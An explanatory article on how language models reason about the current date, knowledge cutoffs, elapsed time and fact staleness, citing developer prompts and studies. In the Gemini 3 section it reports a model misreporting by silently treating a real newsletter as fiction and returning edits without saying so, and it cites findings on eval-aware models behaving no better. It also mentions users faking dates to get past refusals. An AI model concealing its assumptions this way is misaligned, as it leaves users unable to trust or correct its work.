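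Surprisal also rose after 1840 in models for which that year was not a cutoff. Even in a GPT-2 model trained on a collection that contained the test history itself, surprisal relative to the modern model was 9% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. High surprisal may therefore reflect a text's style or subject rather than its date.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found much the same gradual pattern in several models trained on historical text. The models' surprise began to rise around the cutoff, in some cases shortly before it. The researchers did not think this measure alone could rule out later text in the training data, so they also asked the models whether they knew of each event.

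Failing to recall a single event gives a model only weak evidence that the event came after its training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 had a refusal rate of 95.1% for events after December 2024 and 46.8% for the two years before, so a refusal is only about twice as likely for a later event. If the two periods were equally likely beforehand, one refusal raises the probability that the event came after the cutoff from 50% to roughly 67%. Several refusals would raise it further, but by less than doubling the odds each time would suggest if all the events are from one subject that the model knows badly.

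Even conclusive evidence that an event came after the training cutoff may not change the model's estimate of the date much, because the estimate could already assume that some time has passed. The event helps if its date is given, or if it must have taken a while to come about, such as the second anniversary of a product that does not appear in the model's training data.

### Naming a date or declining to

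When someone asks such a model what year it is, the reply "I have no way of knowing" leaves out most of what the model could work out, though it is defensible in the sense that the model can't check. In the first worked case, the answer "2027" would be right seven times out of nine.

Declining also doesn't remove the date assumption from the model's other answers. A model that declines to name the year and is then asked for the age of someone born on 1 March 1990 still has to assume a current date. If it uses the year of its cutoff without saying so, the user can't notice the assumption. In the worked case, the person is 36 with probability 2/9, 37 with probability 13/18 and 38 with probability 1/18. "Probably 37, assuming it is now between March 2027 and February 2028" gives the most likely age and tells the user how to correct it.

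If the model says only "It is 2027", a user may think it looked up the date. Giving a range prevents this and takes only a few extra words. In the worked case, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from late October 2026 to early March 2028. A good reply would say that it is probably 2027, perhaps late 2026 or early 2028, and that the model is estimating from its cutoff. The worked case took the cutoff as known, so the range should be wider if the model is also unsure of that.

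A model has the most reason to decline to guess when the task needs an exact day. In the worked case, even the most likely days each have a probability of about 1 in 365, so a best guess is useless for dating a contract or counting the days to a court deadline. The model should instead read the clock if it has a tool for that, and otherwise ask the user or leave the date blank. It can still give the year it thinks most likely if that helps with another part of the task.

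## Telling a model the date, and why it may not believe it

A model does not have to estimate the date if the prompt includes it. It still has to combine that date with knowledge that ends earlier, and developers differ in how much they help with this. Some models have also rejected a correct date.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic has used the same basic instruction since at least July 2024. In that month's prompts for Opus 3 and Haiku 3, Anthropic gave the current date, said that the model's knowledge was last updated in August 2023, and told the model to answer as a highly informed person from August 2023 would if they were talking to someone from the current date. The wording may be older. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) reports that the company started publishing its prompts only in August 2024, and that its researcher Amanda Askell had explained one in detail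 in March 2024.

The instruction uses two dates, an earlier one that the model's facts come from and a later one that is the present. On 12 July 2024, they were more than ten months apart. A well-informed person who had missed ten months of news would not insist that it was still August 2023 or make up what had happened since.

Later prompts go into more detail about those missing months. In one for Haiku 3.5, whose knowledge ran to the start of December 2024, Anthropic told the model to answer questions about the US election of November 2024 but warn that its information might be limited. If asked about anything after the cutoff, the model was to say that it could not know. This suits a model that knows less about the last months before its cutoff.

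By April 2026, in the prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave a "reliable knowledge cutoff" instead of the date of the last update. It still told the model to answer as an informed person would, now one in January 2026. For questions such as who holds an elected office, it told the model to give the latest answer it had and admit that it might be outdated.

The prompt for Fable 5.1 moves that person to June 2026. Anthropic also tells the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot check, and to point the user to web search. If a user says on 20 November 2026 that Fable 5.2 has come out, the model should not call this false just because its training data doesn't mention the release. Users can also switch models mid-conversation, so Anthropic warns Fable 5.1 that earlier replies giving a different cutoff may be accurate.

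In its prompting guide, Google suggests that developers using Gemini 3 Flash add a passage telling the model to follow the current time it has been given when it writes search queries. The passage ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." A second suggested line gives the model's cutoff as January 2025. The focus on search queries makes sense because a model that assumes it is still 2024 may put "2024" in its query and get old pages back. But the passage gives only the year, so developers still have to supply the day, and they have to change the passage on 1 January 2027.

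OpenAI's format for its open gpt-oss models has one line for the cutoff and one for the current date. In OpenAI's published example, the cutoff is June 2024 and the current date is 28 June 2025. That cutoff matches the one in OpenAI's safety documentation for the models. Including it also supplies information that the models don't reliably give on their own, as their answers to Pęzik and colleagues showed.

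| | Current date | Cutoff | How to handle the time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Inserted by the app | End of June 2026 | Answer as an informed person from June would, and say when an answer may be outdated |
| Google, suggested for Gemini 3 Flash | Supplied by the developer, with a reminder that the year is 2026 | January 2025 | Use the current date in search queries |
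| OpenAI, example for gpt-oss | 28 June 2025 | June 2024 | No instruction in these lines |

As the experiments on verb tense showed, a stated date does not change everything a model writes.

### Programs that leave the date out

Anthropic's app prompts do not apply to API calls. The same seems to be true of Google's. In the developers' thread *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a programmer asked whether the API supplies the date or every request has to include it. Other users thought the API does not supply it, and one said a quick test had confirmed this. Google did not reply in the thread.

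Adding the date did not solve every problem for these users. One reported that the model still got confused in a project full of words like "yesterday" and "now", even with the date in its instructions. Another gave several Gemini models a list of dates and asked for the days of the week, and many answers were wrong. A program that handles appointments should therefore supply the weekday with the date, which adds only one word.

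OpenAI has added text to some API requests. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a company representative confirmed that OpenAI appended a sentence giving the knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o mini. Without it, the model could not identify its cutoff and made more mistakes about the previous year. OpenAI could have asked developers to add the sentence themselves, but some might not have read the documentation.

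An incorrect automatic line can do harm. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users reported that requests to GPT-5.4 included the current date and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The model cited that cutoff and would not reliably state later facts, although one user had gotten news from as late as June 2025 out of it without a web search. If these reports are right, the outdated line kept the model from using about a year of its knowledge.

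Some developers object even to a correct date, as in another thread titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. A test should give a model the same input every time, and an inserted date changes the input daily. It also interferes when a developer wants to set a different date, because the model then receives two dates.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early and could not convince it that the year was 2025.

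*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* includes Karpathy's own account, in which the model accused him of tricking it. When he gave it news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, it replied that they were fake and listed the "dead giveaways" that AI had generated them. It said the same about thumbnails in Google Image Search results. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once the model could search, it accepted the date, and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that it apologised.

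Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, it conflicted with what the user said, and developers generally want the model to favor the system prompt in such conflicts. His case is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the model itself than it first appears.

A second case in the same article does not have this problem. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In the summary of its reasoning that Google displays, the model treated that date as an imagined future, the newsletter as fiction, and the existence of GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as doubtful. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

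Blair could not have learned from the reply that the model had mistaken the newsletter for fiction. This matters because people edit fiction and journalism differently. The model had decided to check the text for flow and internal consistency, and an editor who thinks a newsletter is fiction has no reason to point out a wrong product name or date.

The problem continued after the launch. In February 2026, a user posted excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on a few questions about current affairs. The model found the correct head of the US Department of War, but described its search results as possibly coming from satire or an alternate reality, because they had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. It classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative future models. When the user asked about the vice president hosting a talk show, the reasoning described the results as almost certainly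 simulated and cited the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as support. For a question about the most surprising events of the year so far, it included the possibilities that the system clock was wrong or that the user wanted a forecast.

The answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback in these cases was the time and tokens the model used to build a hypothetical world to answer from. But the traces also show that a search tool does not reliably fix the problem. Search results settled the matter in Karpathy's case, but here the model doubted them.

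These are anecdotes from people who noticed something odd, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. One user quoted in the same article said such doubts came up in a substantial fraction of their sessions in Cursor, a code editor.

### The argument from fiction

The model's reasoning in these cases comes down to a short argument:

1. The date I have been given is later than anything in my training data.
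2. In my training data, texts set on such dates were fiction, forecasts or hypothetical cases.
3. Therefore this text is fiction, a forecast or a test.

The first premise is true, and the second is nearly true. A text written in 2024 can mention November 2025 in a novel, an economic forecast or the terms of a lease, but it cannot report what happened then.

The conclusion does not follow, because the second premise only describes how developers collect text. Training data stops at the cutoff, so it cannot include a genuine report from a later date. Such reports would be missing whether the conversation was real or staged. The model has learned what dates after its cutoff meant in texts written before the cutoff, and has applied that to texts written after it.

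What the model needs is the probability that a conversation is staged, given that its date is later than the cutoff:

P(staged | later date) = P(later date | staged) × P(staged) / P(later date)

Every ordinary conversation takes place after the cutoff, so P(later date | ordinary) is 1, where "later date" means a date after the cutoff. This probability can't be higher for staged conversations, so a later date can never make it more likely that a conversation is staged.

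A date after the model's training cutoff usually makes it less likely that a conversation is staged. Suppose that 5% of conversations are staged, and that half of those use a date after the cutoff, as all real conversations do. Seeing a later date then lowers the probability of staging from 5% to 0.025/0.975, or about 2.6%. Even if half of all conversations were staged, the probability would fall to one third. A date before the cutoff should arouse suspicion, because it cannot be today's date. Gemini 3 made the opposite inference and treated a date after its cutoff as suspicious.

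A date in November 2025 was plausible for Gemini 3 Pro, whose stated cutoff is January 2025. About ten months is an ordinary delay between cutoff and release, and people start using a model as soon as it is released. A date in 2050 would be strange for a model with a 2025 cutoff, because few people will be using it then.

Some real headlines are likely to seem improbable to a model whose training data ends a year before the current date, because a great many improbable things could happen in a year. If there are a thousand of them and each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen, and those ten will be in the news. A model may mistake their improbability for evidence that somebody invented the headlines.

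Some of what Gemini 3 doubted happened before its stated cutoff, including Donald Trump's election to a second term in November 2024. This fits the earlier finding that models know little about the final months before their cutoff, and it means that a model places the end of its data too early.

Every model's data stops at its cutoff, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain why Gemini 3 in particular has trouble with the date. Blair suspects that Google trained it on so many tests that it came to expect them everywhere. During casual coding tasks, she asked it for the probability that she was evaluating it, and its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. These answers fit her explanation but don't establish it, since the question itself suggests a test. The time since the cutoff may also have contributed. Google gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3, so by February 2026 the model was more than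 a year past it. Google gives the same cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in May 2026.

Another possible factor is a tendency to guess instead of answering "I don't know". When Gemini 3 Pro did not give the right answer on a test of factual knowledge described in the same article, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 88% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model with this tendency may declare the evidence fake when it could reasonably say that it has no information about November 2025.

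Suspecting a test may not make a model behave better. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* put Gemini in scenarios designed to tempt it into unethical actions, and found that it behaved hardly any better when its reasoning clearly showed that it thought the situation was contrived. The scenarios were not about dates, but the result counts against the idea that needless suspicion is harmless.

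### When a stated date deserves doubt

A model has some reason to doubt a date it is given. A date in a prompt may be a typo or may be left over from the day someone wrote the instructions. An app may also insert the date at the start of a conversation and not update it later. Researchers invent dates for their tests, and some users have a motive to lie. For example, a user might claim that an embargo has ended, or that an offer is still open, so that the model will do something it would otherwise refuse.

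Anthropic already tells Fable 5.1 not to take a user's word for when a work was published. The model may reproduce poems and song lyrics first published before 1929, but it has to use its own knowledge of the publication year. Anthropic also warns the model about text in a user's message that is presented as coming from Anthropic, so a date in such text should carry less weight than one in the system prompt.

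None of this supports Gemini 3's conclusion that it was still 2024. The claim that today is exactly 18 November 2025 could be false, but time has passed since the cutoff in every conversation the model will ever have. If a user's date turns out to be invented, the model should return to its own estimate, made from the cutoff and the usual delays, rather than to the year its data ended. Even if Karpathy had forged every article he showed it, 2024 would have been a bad guess for a model with data up to January 2025.

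Wrongly accepting a plausible date will also probably do less harm than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose the prompt gives the date as 12 February 2026 and the user asks who runs a government department. If the date is real, the model should search for the current head, and if the conversation is a test, the tester most likely wants the same thing, so rejecting the date helps in neither case. Where a false date could do damage, as with a legal deadline, the model can still check the date or say which one it is relying on.

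Developers can help by presenting the date as a fact and explaining that the model was trained some time ago, so unfamiliar news is to be expected. This explanation addresses the mistaken inference directly. Anthropic's comparison to an informed person talking to someone from a later date does much the same in a few words. Nobody seems to have tested whether Gemini 3 would have accepted the date with such a prompt. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts it, and advises developers to declare the supplied context the only source of truth for the session. That advice is for invented scenarios, such as a world without crabs. Using it for the date might produce the right year, but it would also present the real date like a fictional premise.

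### Answering as of an earlier date

Sometimes people instead want a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. An investor may want to know whether a model could have predicted last year's share prices, and a historian may want to simulate a decision without hindsight. The prompt then tells the model to use no information from after a certain date, called a prompted cutoff. This is harder than accepting a later date, because the model has to avoid using facts it has rather than allow for facts it lacks.

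Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured how often models fail at this. They call it leakage when an answer uses information from after the prompted cutoff. The models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. There were four tasks:

- **Share prices.** The model predicts the price of one of seven large US technology companies a year after the prompted cutoff. A prediction within 3% of the real price counts as leakage.
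- **Event dates.** The model gives the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, that took place a week, a month or a year after the prompted cutoff. The right date counts as leakage.
- **Wikipedia facts.** The model lists facts about a topic. A fact counts as leakage if it is missing from the version of the page at the prompted cutoff but appears in the latest version.
- **Research papers.** The model lists notable papers in a field of computer science. A paper that first appeared on or after the prompted cutoff counts as leakage.

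For the first two tasks, the researchers also asked each question without a cutoff in the prompt and kept only those the model answered correctly. Otherwise, a model that failed to give a price because it had never learned it would have appeared to be following the cutoff.

They compared five kinds of prompt. The plain version only told the model to suppose that it was at a certain date. The instructed version added that it must not use any later information. In the self-checked version, the model first answered the plain prompt, then had to say whether it had used later information and, if so, answer again. The table gives the percentage of leakage for these three, in that order:

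| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6 / 7.2 / 5.4 | 86.6 / 43.9 / 26.0 | 36.2 / 5.9 / 6.6 |
| Event dates, one week later | 67.3 / 38.0 / 34.1 | 60.3 / 26.7 / 2.7 | 97.4 / 97.7 / 20.0 |
| Event dates, one year later | 12.1 / 3.5 / 4.2 | 27.9 / 1.9 / 4.2 | 86.1 / 71.7 / 3.8 |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5 / 10.2 / 12.5 | 19.8 / 20.8 / 23.2 | 13.8 / 14.0 / 14.8 |
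| Research papers | 82.0 / 86.1 / 80.9 | 66.2 / 80.5 / 40.3 | 78.4 / 77.3 / 38.5 |

Naming an earlier date alone did little to stop GPT-4o and Claude from recalling share prices. An explicit ban helped a lot with prices, and it also helped those two models with event dates. It made almost no difference to the Wikipedia facts, and on research papers two of the three models leaked more with the ban than without it. Prompts that gave a worked example or asked for step-by-step reasoning were no more dependable. Step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's leakage on share prices to 5.4% but left Claude's at 79.7%.

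A ban on using information from after the prompted cutoff works for share prices but not for papers. A share price question names the day it is about, so the model can compare that day with the cutoff. To leave out a paper, the model needs its publication date, and Liu and colleagues suggest that training puts little emphasis on those dates. The test by Herel and colleagues also showed that models are generally weak at dating things.

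A model can have low leakage and still reason badly from the earlier date. The researchers also compared the models' share price predictions with those of human analysts. GPT-4o's predictions differed from the analysts' by an average of 72 dollars with the plain prompt and 491 dollars with the ban. It had stopped repeating the real price, but many of its new predictions must have been unrealistic. Gemini's average difference rose only from 78 to 85 dollars, so a model can avoid the real price and still give a sensible number. Some of the remaining 5% to 7% of leakage may be luck, since a forecast made without knowing the real price will occasionally land within 3% of it.

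The event questions have a different weakness. They use "was" to request the date of an event that the model is told to suppose has not happened yet, so the only correct response is to decline. A model that gives the date may have ignored the prompted cutoff, or it may have inferred from the contradiction that the user wanted the real date. Either could explain Gemini's 97%. Leakage was higher when the event came a week after the prompted cutoff than when it came a year after. Liu and colleagues think that models associate events with a rough period and do not compare exact dates.

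The forecasts in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* showed that newer models still have the problem. Changing a model's internal states, as Merchant and Levy did, reduces hindsight but does not remove it.

It is safer to test a trading strategy with a model whose training data actually ends before the test period. An old model works for recent years, and a model trained only on historical text works for earlier periods. These models are usually less capable than current ones, but they cannot have memorized the prices they are asked to predict.

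## Time that passes during a conversation or a task

A model can have the right date at the start of a session and the wrong one by the end, because the program running it may put the date in the prompt once and never update it. That date is current or nearly so at first, but it can be days old when a user returns to a chat, or hours old when an agent (a model that carries out a long task by calling tools) works through the night. This delay is separate from the time since the model's cutoff, which is usually months before the conversation starts.

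current date and time = last clock reading + time since that reading

The model has the reading in its context, but it has the time since then only if a program adds it.

### How a correct date becomes a wrong one

Suppose a user opens a chat on Friday 4 December 2026, and the app puts that date in the system prompt. The user mentions a dentist's appointment "tomorrow", then returns to the same chat on Monday 7 December and asks, "What should I get done tomorrow?" The appointment was on Saturday, but the user is now asking about Tuesday 8 December. A model that still uses Friday as today's date will take "tomorrow" to mean Saturday both times and may plan the day around the dentist.

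Updating the date in the system prompt to Monday lets the model interpret the new question correctly. But Friday's message has no date of its own, so the model may place the appointment on Tuesday. The model also needs the date of each message.

Time zones can cause the same error even when the clock reading is fresh. At 23:30 on Sunday 6 December in San Francisco, it is 07:30 on Monday 7 December in UTC, the reference time that many servers use. If the program passes on the server's date without a time zone, the model will interpret "tomorrow" as Tuesday, while the user means Monday. In winter, San Francisco's date differs from the UTC date from 16:00 until midnight, a third of the day. In Tokyo, nine hours ahead of UTC, the server's date is a day behind from midnight until 09:00.

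The program can avoid this by including the user's offset from UTC, as in 2026-12-06T23:30-08:00. The developer tanaikech tried something similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 6 June 2025. The model was asked through the API for the date of a lunch "the day after tomorrow" and first answered 28 October 2023. It correctly answered 8 June when given the current time and the time zone, Asia/Tokyo. The test took place in the afternoon in Tokyo, when the UTC date was the same, so it could not have revealed a time zone error.

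### What a model can tell about a pause

A pause between messages leaves nothing in the context, so a model cannot sense it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, suggest that a model could still estimate how long it spends writing from the length of its output:

time spent = number of tokens × seconds per token

A model can estimate elapsed time from the length of its own output only if it has information about its generation speed and that speed is fairly steady. This method doesn't work for the user's messages, because a person can spend an hour on one line or paste in ten pages in a second.

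The researchers showed six open models 300 pairs of replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. From the text alone, the models were right 66.8% to 91.5% of the time. The researchers then added token counts and misleading timestamps that indicated the longer reply had taken less time. The two smallest models went by the timestamps in only 12.9% and 16.3% of cases, two larger ones in 40.1% and 48.8%, and two that reason before answering in 94.3% and 99.1%. The models evidently associate longer text with more time, and the reasoning models were much better at relying on the timestamps instead. But the models were comparing finished texts, so the test does not show that they sense time passing.

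Newer models also depend on written clues to judge how much time has passed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to estimate how long tasks they had just finished had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the session's timestamps, and by 5.38 when the time clues were removed. Without the clues, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were typically off by a factor of about 2.6. The transcripts without time clues also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from difficult exam questions, where reasoning probably takes up much of the time. On the other tasks, all three models' estimates were typically off by factors between 1.4 and 2.0.

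The agents also differed in how closely they kept to a requested working time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. In one run, Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer a question, reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

Models tend to overestimate how long a task will take them. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that their estimates were four to seven times too long, with models predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. The AgentTime forecasts were also mostly too long, though by less. A model that uses such estimates to work out the current time will arrive at a time that is too late.

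### Repeating a lookup or relying on the old result

An agent that looked up a share price earlier in a conversation has to decide whether to look it up again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with a dataset called TicToc. Each conversation ends with a question that the model can answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Each conversation has three versions, with different gaps before the last question. The gaps are around three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing information such as share prices, and around three minutes, three days and three months for information that hardly changes.

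At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored the models as follows:

alignment = ½ × (share of needed lookups made + share of needless lookups avoided)

The score is the average of how often a model calls the tool when a lookup is needed and how often it refrains when one isn't, so a model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that never calls it. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%.

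Without timestamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B repeated nearly every lookup, whether or not it was needed, while the OpenAI and Qwen models skipped most of them. Adding timestamps led most models to repeat more lookups, both needed and needless. Models also made more lookups in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed. They may have been using the number of turns to estimate elapsed time.

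Most models did no better when the researchers stated the gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", and a few gained one to four points, so difficulty with subtraction does not explain the low scores. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering quoted a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. All 18 models are now old, but tests on newer ones have found a similar problem.

### Knowing the time without using it

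*Before You Continue* (2026) introduces a benchmark called TASC, in which a user asks for help with something that may break a time limit mentioned earlier. In one case, the user has a tooth extraction under sedation at 11:30 and must stop drinking clear fluids two hours before. At 10:05, the user asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the user should have stopped drinking 35 minutes earlier.

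The 13 models tested gave the right elapsed or remaining time 92.4% of the time when asked directly, but noticed only 30.5% of the broken rules. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Times calculated correctly | Broken rules caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 47.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 99.6% | 27.8% | 2.1% |
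| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | 8.2% | 1.4% |

In a separate set of 33 scenarios, the researchers asked each model both kinds of question about the same situation. Models missed the broken rule in 62.1% of the cases where they calculated the time correctly. When a conversation contained no times, models asked how long it had been in only 3.7% of cases.

These percentages don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use, because the researchers chose cases that would bring out differences between models. In addition, other models assigned most of the labels, and a human annotator agreed with them only moderately on the main set. But the difference between how well models calculate the time and how well they use it is too large for either problem to explain.

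Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested five models on longer absences, in Chinese and with a clock tool available. In one case, a user books a health check for 6 May, returns to the chat on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The stored notes still include an instruction to fast before the check. The model should treat the appointment as past without assuming that the user attended.

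Calling the clock often did not help. After the appointment date, the models still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of the 92 replies for which they had called the clock, and in 31 of the 32 for which they had not. Across three versions of the test, 116 of 346 replies treated the appointment as upcoming even though the model had stated in its reasoning that the date was past. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced all but five of these 116 replies, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none.

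One common mistake resembles the Friday and Monday example. The notes included an earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day, and some replies repeated it as if "tonight" meant the current evening. An app that stores notes can prevent this by replacing words like "tonight" with calendar dates when it saves each note.

### Timestamps, clock tools and rules for rechecking

A timestamp on each message adds only a few tokens and puts the date next to words like "tomorrow" that depend on it. In matched TASC cases, models caught 36.1% of broken rules when the messages had timestamps. They caught 18.6% when the system prompt gave the current time and the conversation gave the time of the event, although they could calculate the elapsed time either way. The researchers know of no widely used chat product that timestamps each message. An overnight run may have no new user messages,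 so the program would have to timestamp the tool results.

A clock tool gives an exact reading when the model needs one, but each reading requires an extra call and a short wait. The tool helps only if the model calls it. In tests by Su and colleagues, four models called the clock in 157 of 168 replies when the prompt gave no date, but a fifth model called it in only 1 of 42.

The program can also compare the dates itself and give the model the result. Su and colleagues compared three kinds of added information with the clock tool alone, counting replies that still treated a past event as upcoming:

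| Information added | Clock tool alone | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's request | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A clock reading already in the context | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| A note that the event's date had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

The note worked best, but it requires a program that can identify which date matters. It can also lead models to treat a planned event as completed. In 54% of replies with the note, the models used words associated with completion, though nobody had recorded whether the user went. The researchers only searched for certain words, so some of those replies may have been suitably cautious.

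Stating the elapsed time without saying what follows from it helps less. In TASC, it raised the share of broken rules caught from 33.6% to 41.6%. Stating the time may help more when the whole task must be finished before a deadline. In the negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents often did substantially better when they were told the remaining time at every turn than when they were told only the total limit.

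A rechecking rule sets when the model should read the clock or repeat a lookup, and the right interval depends on how fast the fact being checked changes. In the TicToc experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that a general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. A rule such as "check again after an hour" also needs timestamps or a program that tracks the time since the last check.

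Frequent reminders can also lead to needless actions. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) took agents through a simulated week in which they had to do things at the right moment, such as taking medication at 21:00, and could see the time only by querying a clock. It scored them using F1, which penalises both missed and needless actions. The best setup, which let the agent choose whether to receive a reminder every 30 or 60 minutes, scored 65.1%. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes scored 57.8% because they led to many needless actions.

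Training can make models use timestamps better. In *TIME*, Das (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on dated conversations, some with turns containing only a timestamp to represent silence. The model's score on a test of 77 conversations with time clues rose from 37.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Before training, with thinking off, it handled time zone changes fairly well but did poorly after long gaps.

### Where to put a date that changes

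With every new message, the program sends the model the whole conversation again. To avoid reprocessing it all, providers cache the work done on the earlier text. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, the cached text must match the start of the new request exactly, and everything after a change has to be recomputed. If the current time is at the top of the prompt, the whole cache therefore becomes useless each time it changes.

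Reading from the cache is cheap, but Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* puts the price of writing to it at 1.25 times the normal input price, or twice the normal price for a cache that lasts an hour. Suppose a program sends 20,000 tokens of fixed instructions ten times, and reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price. If a changing time comes before the instructions, the program writes them to the cache again on every request and pays for the equivalent of 250,000 tokens. If the time comes after the instructions, it pays for the equivalent of 25,000 tokens on the first request and 2,000 on each of the other nine, or 43,000 in all.

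Basedash's *how a timestamp was busting our prompt cache* describes a problem caused by including the time in the company's system prompt. Because the time changed every second, the company paid to write the cache on every turn but never used it. It solved the problem by moving the time into a message sent with each turn.

Anthropic puts the date a few lines from the end of Fable 5.1's system prompt, which, as Willison notes, makes sense for caching. The long instructions before it can stay cached when the date changes. But the conversation comes after the system prompt, so changing the date there still means reprocessing every message. Timestamps on the messages avoid this as long as the program never rewrites the old ones. That is possible with a fixed time such as "sent at 09:15 on 7 December", but not with a label such as "sent 5 minutes ago", which would have to change on every turn.

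*ChronoState* (2026) explores keeping the clock out of the prompt by giving the model the elapsed time as a hidden number. For an ordinary app, the extra processing needed to update the date matters mainly during an active conversation. When the user in the example returns on Monday, even an hour-long cache has expired, so the program has to reprocess the whole conversation anyway and can correct the date without extra processing.

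## How long facts stay true, and when to answer, qualify or look up

A model that knows the current date and its cutoff can calculate the time between them, but it also needs to know roughly how fast the fact in question changes. The name of a capital city almost never changes in ten months, but a share price that old is useless. FreshQA divides facts into unchanging, slow-changing and fast-changing, which is a start, but a model needs a more numerical estimate to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

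### Predicting how long a fact will last

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced fact duration prediction, the task of estimating how long a fact remains true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" has a duration of four years.

Researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict how long a fact stays true. They turned each question and its answer into a statement, then added the word "lasting" and two blanks. The training examples came from dated Wikidata records and from news stories that mention a length of time, such as a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. One version of the model gave a single duration, and another gave a probability for each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. On time-dependent questions from real web searches, predictions were within three years of the true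 duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. Three years is a wide margin, though, since most of these facts last between one and ten years.

The prediction then lowers the model's confidence in its answer:

adjusted confidence = confidence × P(duration ≥ elapsed time)

If a model is 80% confident in an answer and the predictor gives a 70% chance that such a fact lasts at least as long as the elapsed time, multiplying the two gives an adjusted confidence of 56%. A system can withhold answers whose adjusted confidence falls below a threshold.

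Zhang and Choi tested this on two systems, now obsolete, whose data ended in 2018. They asked 322 questions and marked the answers as of 2021, by which time 157 of the correct answers had changed. The calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.265 to 0.131 for the system that answered from memory and from 0.433 to 0.235 for the one that searched an old copy of Wikipedia. Lowering confidence equally on every question was enough to reduce the errors to 0.180 and 0.259, so most of the gain came from lower confidence overall and the rest from identifying the facts most likely to have expired.

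They also used the predictions to decide when to search. The system searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia if the predicted chance that the fact had changed was at least 50%, and otherwise answered from memory. It got 20.5% of the questions right while searching for fewer than half of them, compared with 19.6% when it searched every time. That difference is about three questions, so the real benefit was fewer searches.

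Later researchers also tried a yes-or-no version of the task. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions in seven languages and had linguists label each answer as stable or changing. A small classifier trained on these questions reached an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1. A question's wording can mislead the classifier, which labelled the answer to "How many works has Stephen King written?" as stable even though a living author can publish more. For finer detail, *Chronocept* (2025) uses a skewed probability curve to show when a statement is likely to be valid.

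### The chance that a fact still holds

The simplest way to turn a duration into a probability is to assume that a fact is equally likely to change in every month, however long it has already lasted. If facts of some kind have a mean life of L months, the probability that one still holds after t months is

S(t) = exp(−t / L)

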